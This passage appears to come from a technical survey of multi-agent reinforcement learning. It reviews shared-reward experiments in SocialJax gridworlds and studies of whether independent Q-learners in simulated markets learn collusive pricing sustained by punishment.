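In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues trained IPPO on each of nine gridworlds twice, once with each agent receiving its own reward and once with all agents receiving a common one. The common reward gave a higher return in every gridworld.

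They also tried settings in between, using a scheme called reward exchange. An agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents, so that it ends up with

$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

The setting can be expressed as the ratio of the weight an agent puts on another agent's reward to the weight it puts on its own. This ratio is 0 with individual rewards and 1 with a common reward. In Clean Up, which has seven agents, a ratio of 0.5 means that an agent keeps a quarter of its own reward and receives an eighth of each other agent's. The table shows mean returns for six of the games.

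| Game | Individual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coins, two players collect coins in two colours, one colour for each player. Picking up any coin earns a player 1, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both agents pick up everything, the pair gains 1 per coin and loses 2 on half of them, so it averages zero. With a ratio of x, taking the other player's coin is worth 1 − 2x, where taking one's own is worth 1. That is still a gain at 0.25, but it is zero at 0.5 and a loss above that. Returns rise to 93 at 0.25 and 162 at 0.5, then barely increase, presumably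 because at 0.5 agents already gain nothing for the time spent walking to the other player's coin.

In Clean Up, agents earn reward by picking apples, but apples grow only if at least three agents clean a nearby river, and cleaning earns the cleaner nothing directly. A selfish agent that tries cleaning alone gets no apples, so it has no reward to learn from, and the return with individual rewards is 0.

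A common reward fixes the incentive but makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped. Every apple that any of the seven agents picks raises everyone's reward equally, whether an agent was cleaning, picking or standing around, so an agent can also benefit from the others' work without contributing. Guo and colleagues suggest that a ratio of 0.5 does best because it keeps part of the link between an agent's actions and its reward, but they didn't test this explanation separately. The runs varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 340 around the mean of 1,780. The gap between 1,780 and 970 is large compared with that spread, but the ordering of the intermediate ratios is less certain.

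Coop Mining has the smallest proportional gap of the six. An agent can mine iron alone for 1 point, or mine gold with one to three others for 8 points each. Mining gold rewards every participant directly, so even selfish agents do fairly well, and a ratio of 0.25 is enough to get nearly the best return.

The two Harvest games are versions of the commons game that Perolat and colleagues used, and they differ mainly in their walls. On the map where walls split the apples between two rooms, a ratio of 0.75 gets within 5% of the best return. On the open map, only a fully common reward gets that close, probably because one greedy agent can ruin every patch.

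Calculating incentives predicts the results less well in Gift Refinement. A token triples when given away, so the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3. Giving should therefore benefit the giver at any ratio above one third. Yet the return was only 342 at a ratio of 0.75, compared with 505 under a common reward. Changing the incentives removes the reason to defect, but the agents still have to discover that giving is beneficial.

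None of the improved results is an exception to the defection finding, because the agents received part of one another's rewards. The first column is the relevant one for that finding, and it shows that IPPO did much worse with individual rewards than with shared ones.

### One network or several?

In many of IPPO's best-known results, a single network controlled all the agents and learned from all of their experience, so the agents weren't strictly independent learners. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues shared both the policy network and the critic. Yu and colleagues did the same wherever the agents had identical roles, and Guo and colleagues also used shared networks for their main training curves.

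Papers use the term IPPO differently. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) defines it as giving each agent its own policy, critic and reward. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses IPPO for agents with separate networks and IPPO-PS for the version with shared networks.

Sharing networks between agents can make a large difference on team tasks. When Yu and colleagues gave each agent its own networks, MAPPO's win rate fell from 88.3% to 11.4% on 6h_vs_8z (see the table of StarCraft results) and from 90.6% to 13% on another hard map. They tested only MAPPO, so the effect on IPPO could be smaller, but the StarCraft scores are still weak evidence about what fully separate learners can do.

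Sharing a network doesn't make selfish agents cooperate, however. If one network plays both sides of the prisoner's dilemma, raising its probability of cooperating, p, raises each side's payoff at the rate 3 − 2p, just as in the team game. But IPPO calculates each side's update as if the other side's behaviour were fixed, so each side contributes a slope of −(1 + p) and the shared network learns to defect against itself. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues found that shared and separate networks had nearly identical learning curves when trained with IPPO, under both individual and common rewards. They don't specify which version produced the reward-exchange returns, but the choice probably made little difference to the gap between selfish and shared rewards.

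## What do independent Q-learners do when they set prices against each other?

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two independent Q-learners in a simulated market, and the firms' profits ended up most of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Each firm receives only its own profit, so shared rewards can't explain any cooperation between them. Simulated markets are also easier to analyse than gridworlds, because a formula gives each firm's profit at any pair of prices, without estimating a payoff matrix from trained policies.

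### The market

Two firms sell similar but not identical products. In every period they set prices simultaneously, and each customer buys from one of them or buys nothing. Firm i's share of the customers follows the logit formula

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}.$$

Here, a is the quality of the products and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. Customers switch to the cheaper firm more readily when μ is smaller. In the main experiment a = 2, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25. Each unit costs c = 1 to make, so a firm's profit per period is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

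For these values, *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) gives a static Nash price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925, which maximizes the firms' joint profit. At the Nash price, (2 − 1.473)/0.25 is 2.108 and e^2.108 is 8.23, so each firm serves 8.23/(8.23 + 8.23 + 1), or 47%, of the customers and earns 0.473 × 0.471 = 0.223. At the monopoly price, each firm serves 36.5% of the customers but earns 0.338, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%.

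If the firms could charge only these two prices, their profits would be as follows, with the row firm's profit first.

| | Charge 1.925 | Charge 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.925 | 0.338, 0.338 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| Charge 1.473 | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with both greed (0.368 > 0.338) and fear (0.223 > 0.118). When other prices are allowed, the temptation is even stronger. The best reply to a rival charging 1.925 is about 1.66, which wins 62% of the customers and earns 0.412. If the rival responds by charging the Nash price for ever, as in grim trigger, monopoly pricing is stable when

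$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{0.412-0.338}{0.412-0.223} \approx 0.39.$$

Calvano and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.95. Charging the monopoly price forever is then worth about 6.75, while undercutting once and competing from then on is worth about 4.65. The market is therefore a real dilemma, but repetition could support cooperation between firms that remember past prices.

### How the firms learned

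A Q-table needs a finite list of actions, so Calvano and colleagues gave each firm 15 evenly spaced prices, from about 1.43 to 1.97. Each firm observed the pair of prices from the previous period. There were 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs, so each firm's table held 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. One period of memory is enough for a firm to respond to a price cut.

The firms used the update rule from the first section with a learning rate of 0.15. Each starting estimate was the discounted profit a price would earn against a rival that chose prices at random. The formula above gives the highest starting estimate to a price of about 1.58. This is much closer to the Nash price than to the monopoly price, so the starting estimates did not predetermine the result.

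The probability of exploring in period t was e^(−βt), with β = 0.000004 in the experiment that Calvano and colleagues analysed most closely. A firm chose its price at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million. Random exploration alone updated each estimate about 20 times on average.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. A session ended once neither firm's top-rated price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row, or after a billion periods. There is no theoretical guarantee that two Q-learners will settle on stable strategies, but they did in nearly all sessions, taking from about 400,000 to several million periods depending on the amount of exploration.

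### What they ended up charging

Calvano and colleagues report the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where π̄ is a firm's average profit after convergence, and πᴺ and πᴹ are its profits at the Nash and monopoly prices. The average was 0.85, or a profit of about 0.320 per period. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed.

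In 64% of the sessions, both firms' prices became constant, although in most of these sessions the two firms charged different prices. In the rest, prices settled into repeating cycles, mostly two periods long.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reproduced the result with 1,024 pairs of firms, each trained for two million steps. The average price index was 0.668, which is on a different scale from the 0.85 figure. It corresponds to a price of 1.775. If both firms charged that price, each would earn 0.322, a profit gain of about 0.87. Profit changes little near the monopoly price, so firms can charge noticeably less than a monopolist and still earn nearly as much.

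The firms came close to an equilibrium far more often than they reached one exactly. Calvano and colleagues tested this by holding one firm's final strategy fixed and calculating the other's best response. In about half of the sessions, both firms were playing a best response in the situations that arose, and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2% of discounted profit. Over all 225 situations, including those the firms never reached in normal play, exact best responses were very rare. In the replication, at least one firm could gain by changing its strategy in 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs.

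The firms also priced almost competitively when they had no memory, as theory predicts, because they could not punish a price cut. Their profit gain was only slightly above what the coarse price list alone would produce. The exact Nash price isn't on the list, and if both firms charge the next price above it, the profit gain is already 0.12. When the firms had memory and Calvano and colleagues forced one to undercut for a period, its rival typically cut its own price before both returned to the old level.

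### What changes when the market changes

More patient learners generally earned higher profits, as the theory predicts, whereas in Gathering more patient agents were more aggressive. The profit gain fell with the discount factor, reaching 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35, then rose slightly at lower values. Calvano and colleagues suspect that this rise is a side effect of the algorithm, because a lower discount factor also gives each new profit figure more weight relative to the existing estimate. By their formula for that weight, α(1 − δ), a new figure counts 13 times as much at a discount factor of 0.35 as at 0.95, which makes it harder to learn while the rival is exploring.

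The table gives the average profit gain after other changes.

| Change to the main experiment | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| One firm's unit cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.76 |
| One firm's unit cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| The appeal of buying nothing varies randomly by up to 0.15 | 0.80 |
| The appeal of buying nothing varies randomly by up to 0.25 | 0.70 |
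| A firm enters and leaves the market at random | below 0.60 |
| Products are perfect substitutes | above 0.77 |

Adding firms makes both learning and cooperation harder. A third firm increases the number of estimates from 3,375 to about 50,000, and a fourth increases it to over 750,000, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues let three firms explore more and lowered the learning rate to match, the profit gain recovered to almost 0.75, so part of the drop from 0.85 to 0.64 came from poorer learning.

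The firms still coordinated when their costs differed, although they now also had to settle how to share the profit, which could have prevented them from agreeing on a price. The outcome favoured the less efficient firm. Maximizing joint profit would have required that firm to give up sales to its lower-cost rival, which had no way to compensate it, so their joint profit fell short of the maximum.

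Random entry weakened the findings most. Profits were still well above the competitive level, but both firms were playing best responses in fewer than 10% of sessions, and a price cut would have been profitable in a sizable fraction of cases. The high prices in this version are therefore much weaker evidence of a stable arrangement than those in the main experiment. With 100 more closely spaced prices, the profit gain was still 0.70.

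### Taking turns

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same time. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learners take turns setting prices, so each price lasted two periods. The firms sold identical products that cost nothing to make, and they chose from seven evenly spaced prices from 0 to 1. All customers bought from the cheaper firm, and at price p they bought 1 − p units.

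Each firm saw only its rival's current price, which was still in force when the firm responded to it. In Calvano and colleagues' study, firms needed to remember prices that no longer affected profits. At the monopoly price of 1/2, the firms share the market and earn 0.125 each per period. A firm that cuts to 1/3 takes every customer and earns 0.222. If the rival then undercuts it, the firm sells nothing in the next period, so the two periods are worth 0.222, less than the 0.125 + 0.95 × 0.125 = 0.244 from staying at the monopoly price.

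After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached what Klein defines as a collusive equilibrium, where profits are above the competitive benchmark and neither firm could gain by changing its strategy. The price was at the monopoly level in 241 of them. Klein used a demanding benchmark because taking turns to set prices raises them somewhat even when firms compete. Impatient firms consistently settled on the static Nash outcome. When firms had more prices to choose from, more runs ended in cycles of gradual undercutting and sudden price increases, which still kept average profits high.

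In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), each firm updates its price at random times, with some probability that its rival updates at the same moment. Q-learners colluded more when that probability was higher, so turn-taking is not necessarily better for cooperation than simultaneous pricing. Firms can coordinate when they strictly alternate, but random timing may make coordination harder.

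### Seeing only the market price

In another experiment, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021, *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*) had two Q-learners choose how much to produce without observing each other's choices. The market price was d minus their combined output, where d was 290 or 310 with equal probability, and each firm saw only the last price. A firm therefore often couldn't tell whether a low price came from low demand or from its rival's defection. For example, a firm producing 80 units would see a price of 130 if demand was low and its rival also produced 80, but also if demand was high and its rival had expanded to 100.

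When demand was random and firms saw only the price, the profit gain was still 0.76. It was 0.80 with the same random demand and visible outputs, and 0.84 with fixed demand and visible outputs. The four-point difference between 0.80 and 0.76 understates the effect of hiding outputs, because firms that saw only the price also had a much smaller table to learn. With fixed demand, where firms can infer their rival's output from the price, that smaller table raised the profit gain to 0.90. After allowing for this, Calzolari and colleagues estimate that hiding outputs lowered the profit gain by about nine percentage points. When demand varied more widely, from 250 to 350, the reduction was about 17 points and the profit gain was 0.72.

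A firm that remembers only the last price cannot tell how long a price war has lasted. On average, the learned strategies instead responded in proportion to the fall in price. When the price fell, a firm produced more, but not enough to push the next price as low. The next response was therefore milder, and the price war faded out. Because the firms couldn't tell whether a low price came from a defection or a bad demand shock, they also started price wars after bad shocks when nobody had defected.

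### High profits without any memory

In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) also had Q-learners choose quantities, and most of their firms had no memory. The price was 40 minus total output, and each unit cost 4 to produce. Two firms would together produce 24 units in the static Nash equilibrium, for a joint profit of 288, and 18 units under full collusion, for a joint profit of 324. Waltman's thesis, *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, reprints the full results.

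With a learning rate of 0.5, pairs of firms without memory produced 20.8 units on average and earned 314.7, a profit gain of 0.74. Six firms without memory had a gain of 0.83. None of these firms could detect another's defection, so their high profits were not collusion in the strict sense. Memory and patience together raised the gain to 0.83 for two firms but lowered it to 0.79 for six.

The method of exploration probably explains why Waltman and Kaymak's firms did so well without memory, when the memoryless firms of Calvano and colleagues priced almost competitively. Waltman and Kaymak's firms used Boltzmann exploration, which makes an action less likely the further its estimated value lies below the best one. The amount a firm explores therefore depends on what it has already learned.

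Suppose each firm can produce either 12 units (the Nash quantity) or 10. If both produce 12, they earn 144 each, and if both produce 10, they earn 160 each. If only one produces 10, it earns 140 and the other earns 168. Two firms stuck at 12 estimate the value of producing 12 at 144 and of producing 10 at about 140. If both happen to try 10 in the same period, a learning rate of 0.5 raises each firm's estimate for 10 to 150, which is above 144, so both keep producing 10. Their estimates for 10 then approach 160, while their estimates for 12 stay near 144.

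One firm trying 12 can end this cooperation, while both firms must try 10 to start it. But the gap between a firm's estimates is 16 when the firms cooperate and 4 when they compete, so cooperating firms experiment much less often. At an exploration temperature of 2, the chance that either cooperating firm tries 12 in a given period is about 0.07%, while the chance that two competing firms both try 10 is about 1.4%. Waltman and Kaymak proved that, for two firms with two such quantities and a high enough learning rate, the share of time spent cooperating approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. When they fixed the probability of exploring instead, simulated firms typically spent most of their time at the Nash quantity. Calvano and colleagues used an exploration rate that fell on a set schedule, so it also didn't depend on what the firms had learned.

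### Does it take too long to matter?

Critics object that no real firm would wait for these algorithms to converge. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) uses hourly price changes as a benchmark, and at that rate a million periods last 114 years. According to *Artificial Collusion*, Q-learning can find collusive equilibria "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". The mismatch is clear at a discount factor of 0.95 per period, where profit 100 periods ahead counts for 0.6% as much as profit today. A real firm that changed its prices hourly would discount each period far less, but Klein found that learning failed when the discount factor was too close to 1.

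Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the strategies stop changing. They also suggest that firms could train their software in simulation before using it. This would only partly help, because agents that they paired with new partners after training lost most of their profit gain at first. The new pairs settled down again in less than a tenth of the original time, but a tenth of 114 years is still 11 years. Slow learning is a much weaker objection in financial markets, where a million periods take 28 hours at ten price changes a second.

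Plain Q-learning is too slow for sellers who change prices hourly or daily, but this does not affect whether selfish learners can end up cooperating, and not every algorithm is as slow. Q-learning is slow largely because it updates one table entry at a time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* also tests actor-critic learners, which estimate smooth functions instead. In a subset of runs in the same kind of market, these learners reached collusive prices much faster, with each firm playing a best response to the other.

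## Are the learned high prices sustained by punishment?

Calvano and colleagues found high prices only when their Q-learners could remember past prices, which suggests that the threat of retaliation kept prices up. To look for retaliation directly, they used a forced-deviation test. They took two agents that had trained against each other, made one cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow their learned strategies again.

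### The forced-deviation test

The forced price was the one that would earn the firm the most in that period if the rival kept its usual price. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases both firms were back at their old prices after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced price cut lowered the total discounted profit of the firm that made it, by 3–4% on average.

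The learned strategies did not resemble grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues suggest that grim trigger could not have lasted through training, because a random exploratory price would soon have set off the punishment and trapped both firms at low prices.

Calvano and colleagues also tried every other possible cut. When both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival responded to any cut by lowering its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The firm that had made the cut then moved to nearly the same price, going up 9% after a forced cut to 1.43 but down another 11% after a forced cut to 1.74. They argue that this further fall after a small cut is a sign of punishment, since a system that merely drifts back to its resting point would not first move further away. The argument is weaker for a Q-table than for a smooth system, such as a ball in a bowl, because a Q-table can hold unrelated responses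 to neighbouring prices. Its first move after a disturbance can therefore be in any direction.

Across the paper's settings for learning and exploration, harsher retaliation went with higher profits (a correlation of 0.76), which is further evidence that punishment sustains the high prices. But the correlation may be partly mechanical. The rival cut its price to about 1.5 to 1.6 on average, whatever it had been charging, so the cut was larger when it started from a higher price.

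The basic pattern held when Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on their 1,024 co-trained pairs in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. After one firm was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its own in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 both firms returned to their old prices or their old cycle. The forced cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92%). On average, it gained the firm 0.035 in profit immediately and lost it 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards.

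### Genuine and spurious collusion

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call high prices genuine collusion if a price cut would be unprofitable, and spurious collusion if it would be profitable but the firms have not learned this. They studied two firms selling an identical product that costs 1 to make, to customers who will pay up to 2. Some firms explored at random. Others used optimistic initialization, where the estimated value of every price starts far too high. Each price a firm tries then does worse than estimated, so the firm moves on to another without any random choices.

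With random exploration, firms without memory settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, or at most one price step higher. With optimistic initialization, they settled well above cost, but these high prices were spurious because the firms had no way to punish each other.

Firms with memory but almost no concern for the future also charged high prices under optimistic initialization and competitive prices under random exploration. As the randomly exploring firms became more patient, their prices rose until the firms earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit. In the forced-deviation test, firms retaliated under random exploration, but the optimistic firms that lacked memory or patience did not.

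This is good evidence that the high prices in the 2020 experiments depend on memory and patience. It is weaker evidence that punishment sustains them, because changing either one affects learning as well as incentives. A firm with memory must learn thousands of estimates instead of 15, so it is much more likely to overlook a profitable price cut.

Other studies have found punishment too. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) studies Q-learners in a market simple enough that their strategies can be read directly. The learners came to punish price deviations, and the most successful ones played win-stay lose-shift, repeating a choice that worked and switching after one that did not. In simulated financial trading, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that collusion kept profits high through strategies triggered by price movements under some market conditions, and through a bias in the traders'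 learning under others.

### Why frozen strategies always end in a cycle

Once two firms with one period of memory stop learning, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair.

Suppose each firm can charge a low, middle or high price. That makes nine possible pairs of prices, so some pair must recur within ten periods. From then on, the firms repeat exactly what they did after its first occurrence, so they must end in a cycle, which may be a single pair repeated forever.

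Suppose each firm charges the middle price if both firms charged the middle price or both charged the low price last period, and charges the low price otherwise.

| Last period | This period | Next period |
|---|---|---|
| Both middle | Both middle | Both middle |
| Both low | Both middle | Both middle |
| Any of the other seven pairs | Both low | Both middle |

If one firm cuts its price from middle to low, both charge the low price for a period and then return to the middle. The same happens if one firm raises its price to high. All nine pairs of prices eventually lead to both firms charging the middle price, so that pair is an attractor.

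Prices must end up in a cycle, but they may not return to their old levels. Suppose the second firm instead charges the low price after both firms charged it. After a price cut, both firms charge the low price. Then the first charges the middle price while the second stays low, both go back to low, and they keep alternating between these two pairs of prices.

Moraes and De Losso traced the prices that each of their 1,024 trained pairs of firms would set from all 225 possible pairs of starting prices. In 914 pairs (89%), every starting point led to the same attractor, so the firms were certain to return to their old prices after any forced price cut. The researchers also tested forced price cuts on untrained strategies, using tables filled with random numbers. These returned exactly to their earlier prices in 70% of trials and took 14 periods on average, compared with 99% and 5 periods for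 trained pairs. Training therefore made the return faster and more reliable, but was not required for it.

Calvano and colleagues had already found that 92% of their sessions returned from every starting point. They took this as a sign that the firms had learned to restart cooperation after any disruption. The two studies agree on this result but interpret it differently.

However, a single attractor is not evidence against punishment. The rule in the example is a form of win-stay lose-shift. If the low price is the static Nash price and the middle one is the monopoly price, with the profits given earlier, a firm that undercuts earns 0.368 and then 0.223, worth 0.580 at a discount factor of 0.95. Staying at the middle price for those two periods is worth 0.659. Undercutting in every period does no better, because the firm's profit alternates between 0.368 and 0.223. The threat of low prices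 therefore makes undercutting unprofitable, even though all nine price pairs lead back to the middle price.

So the return to high prices supports neither side. What matters is whether a firm could have gained by deviating.

### Retaliation against higher prices

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises as well as price cuts set off aggressive price wars. A cartel has no obvious reason to punish a member for charging too much, since the others gain that member's customers. When Moraes and De Losso forced one firm up to the monopoly price, its rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average. Epivent and Lambin also found that algorithms could settle on outcomes worse than static Nash and penalize moves away from them.

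In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues reply that this is still genuine collusion, because grim trigger also punishes any departure from the agreed price, upwards or downwards. They are right as a matter of theory, and Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium. It remains unclear why agents that learn by trial and error would acquire this behaviour, which Calvano and colleagues themselves call puzzling.

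The retaliation may be left over from early training. The firms' starting estimates favour a price of about 1.58, the best reply to random pricing, and the average retaliation price of 1.54 is only about one step lower on the price list. If the firms rarely visited unusual pairs of prices later on, their tables may still hold something close to the best reply to random play. That response could make a price cut unprofitable even though nobody designed it as a deterrent. No experiment described here has tested this explanation.

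### A price war without an equilibrium

A forced cut can look punished even when the strategies are not in equilibrium. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in the 2022 version of *Artificial Collusion*, give an example with two prices:

- Firm A charges the high price unless it alone charged the low price last period.
- Firm B charges the high price unless A alone charged the low price last period.

If both firms start at the high price and A is forced to cut, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price. With the profits used above, A gets 0.580 instead of 0.659, the same as it would get against win-stay lose-shift. But if B cuts its price, A does not respond. B could therefore undercut in every period and earn 0.368 each time instead of 0.338, so the two strategies are not an equilibrium. A researcher would see this immediately by forcing B to cut, but not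 by forcing only A.

With only two prices, there are 256 possible pairs of strategies, so den Boer and colleagues could check every one for equilibrium. They then trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners and classified the results.

| Final pair of strategies | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Both win-stay lose-shift | 41% |
| Both grim trigger | 2.4% |
| Both always charge the low price | 3.6% |
| No equilibrium | about 53% |

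Both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time by the end, while 43% of the runs ended in an equilibrium where punishment deters price cuts. Much of the high pricing therefore came from pairs that had not reached a collusive equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learning does not "systematically" learn to collude. The runs that did reach a collusive equilibrium are still some of the clearest exceptions to the defection finding, because the learners were independent, shared no reward and faced a real prisoner's dilemma.

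With 15 prices, the number of possible strategy pairs has 530 digits, so nobody can list the equilibria by checking every pair. Den Boer and colleagues recommend testing permanent price changes as well as one-period cuts. They also object that averages could hide runs in which the rival never retaliated. In a later count, 1,013 of 1,024 pairs retaliated, which largely answers that objection.

### Matching agents with strangers

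If an agent has learned a general rule for punishing price cuts, the rule might also work against a new partner. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained Q-learners in a version of the same market with 20 prices and several cost levels. Co-trained pairs reached profit gains between 0.70 and 0.87 and retaliated after a forced price cut. Eschenbaum and colleagues then froze the agents and paired each with an agent from a training run that differed only in its random seed. Average profits fell to the static Nash level and stayed there.

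When the rematched agents could keep learning, even without exploring, profits recovered much of the way, but only after many periods. Calvano and colleagues had rematched agents that were still learning and seen a similar drop in profit gain, from 0.85 to about 0.20. Moraes and De Losso rematched frozen agents 2,000 times and found that the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, meaning that each agent had adapted to the quirks of one partner. They examined two pairs that had settled on the same high prices. After a forced price cut, the two pairs returned to those prices by different routes. When an agent from one pair played an agent from the other, they ended up at different prices depending on where they started, but never at the original high prices.

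The original pairs could still have been punishing deviations despite the collapse. In the second version of the three-price example, the first firm plays win-stay lose-shift and the second plays grim trigger. Each strategy deters undercutting when it faces a copy of itself. But when the two strategies face each other, the firms never both return to the middle price after a disruption, because the first tries to restart cooperation and the second never cooperates again.

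Starting prices matter for the same reason. Those two firms would stay at the middle price forever if they began there. Moraes and De Losso averaged over all 225 starting pairs of prices, so they mainly measured whether agents that had not trained together could reach high prices, rather than whether they could stay there. The price index was no higher (0.14) when they matched agents from pairs that had settled on the same price.

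Eschenbaum and colleagues found that high profits can persist after rematching if each agent sees only its own last price. At the higher cost levels, profits were still high in training and virtually the same with a new partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues call this robust collusion. But an agent that cannot see its rival's price cannot respond to a price cut, so these high profits are not collusion in the strict sense.

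### Could a firm have done better?

A best-response audit covers all the more elaborate plans that testing one price cut at a time leaves out. With one agent frozen, the other faces a fixed problem with 225 situations, which a computer can solve exactly. The solution is the plan that earns the most discounted profit, given how the frozen agent reacts.

Moraes and De Losso compared the learned strategy of each of their 2,048 agents with the best plan. The best plan beat the learned strategy by 17.5% on average, and by as much as 94%. Only 124 agents were playing an exact best response.

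This is compatible with the finding that a one-period cut usually loses money. In the forced-deviation test, the firm that cuts its price immediately returns to its learned strategy, which often keeps its price low during the price war. A better plan would choose each later price to suit the rival's reaction. The learned retaliation therefore deters a simple undercut but not a well-planned deviation.

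Moraes and De Losso also started each trained agent at a cooperative price against a scripted opponent that played grim trigger. Within four periods, 77% of the agents had undercut the opponent, and they never returned to cooperation. This shows that the agents had no general understanding of what a punisher would do. It is weaker evidence about whether they punished their own partners, because an agent that had learned to defend a different pair of prices would treat the starting prices as a deviation and cut its price, even if its strategy worked well as punishment against the partner it trained with.

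The Q-table was large enough to represent punishment. Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment rules by hand in a table of the same size, one forgiving and one permanent, and both worked as intended. The learned tables showed no comparable structure. An agent's responses to different rival prices correlated only weakly with the most profitable one-period responses, at 0.18 on average.

### How the two counts of equilibria fit together

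An average gain of 17.5% seems hard to reconcile with the results of Calvano and colleagues. Both learners played best responses in about half of the sessions, and the average loss in the situations that arose was only 0.2%.

Part of the difference comes from training. Moraes and De Losso trained their main group for a fixed number of steps and regularly restarted play from random prices. When they retrained five pairs without restarts, stopping only once the strategies met the original study's standard for stability, the average gain from a best response fell to 10.4%. That is still far above 0.2%, though five pairs is a small sample.

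They think the rest of the gap comes from what the original study measured. On their reading, it tested whether a firm could gain by changing one price and then returning to its own strategy. Several changes in a row can be profitable even if no single change is, because the first change leads to prices where the firm's own strategy may be poor.

The 2020 paper leaves unclear whether this reading is right. Calvano and colleagues describe their benchmark as the best response to the rival's final strategy, which suggests a complete plan. But they also say they found it by solving a system of linear equations, which would work only if the firm's own later choices were fixed. They report an average loss of 1.8% across all 225 situations. The two studies are consistent if that is the gain from changing one price, since half a dozen such gains in a row would add up to about 10%, but they conflict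 if it is the gain from a complete plan.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

Moraes and De Losso suggest that the trained pairs are close to a self-confirming equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's beliefs are correct about what actually happens, but may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently, because it never does so.

Q-learners could easily end up this way. As random exploration fades, the firms visit fewer pairs of prices and stop updating their estimates for the others. A firm may then rate a profitable plan as worthless based on a few tries made long ago, when its rival was still pricing at random.

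On this account, punishment is only part of what keeps prices high. Retaliation makes the most obvious price cut unprofitable, but the firms could still gain from other deviations that they haven't learned. In the 2023 paper's terms, collusion is genuine with respect to the first kind of deviation and spurious with respect to the second. Lambin argues that even the apparent punishment is spurious, and that high prices come from the firms learning at the same time. One proposed mechanism is coupling, in which the two firms' value estimates drift together.

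The audit covers one market, with 15 prices, one discount factor and agents that use tables. Its finding that prices must end in a cycle does not carry over directly to agents that use neural networks, though rematching and forced price rises can be tried on any pricing software. The finding also does not contradict the two-price results of den Boer and colleagues. In that study, each firm had only eight estimates to learn, and over two-fifths of the pairs reached an equilibrium sustained by punishment.

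## How can learners keep prices high without any threat?

Learners without memory can't punish a price cut, but they can still cooperate most of the time in a true prisoner's dilemma. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) attributes this to coupling, in which two learners' value estimates move together because both learn from the same run of joint play.

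### The pool game

Two players have 2 dollars each and decide at the same time whether to invest the money in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally, regardless of who invested. A player who doesn't invest also keeps the original 2 dollars.

| | Invest (cooperate) | Keep (defect) |
|---|---|---|
| Invest (cooperate) | 2g, 2g | g, 2 + g |
| Keep (defect) | 2 + g, g | 2, 2 |

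With g = 1.8, each player gets 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3.8 and the other gets 1.8. Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 0.2 and lowers the other player's by 1.8, whatever the other player does.

Banchio and Mantegazza simulated this game with two epsilon-greedy Q-learners that explored 10% of the time and had no memory, so each kept just two estimates. The learners settled on mutual defection when g was low. When g was high, they mostly cooperated, with short spells of joint defection at irregular intervals.

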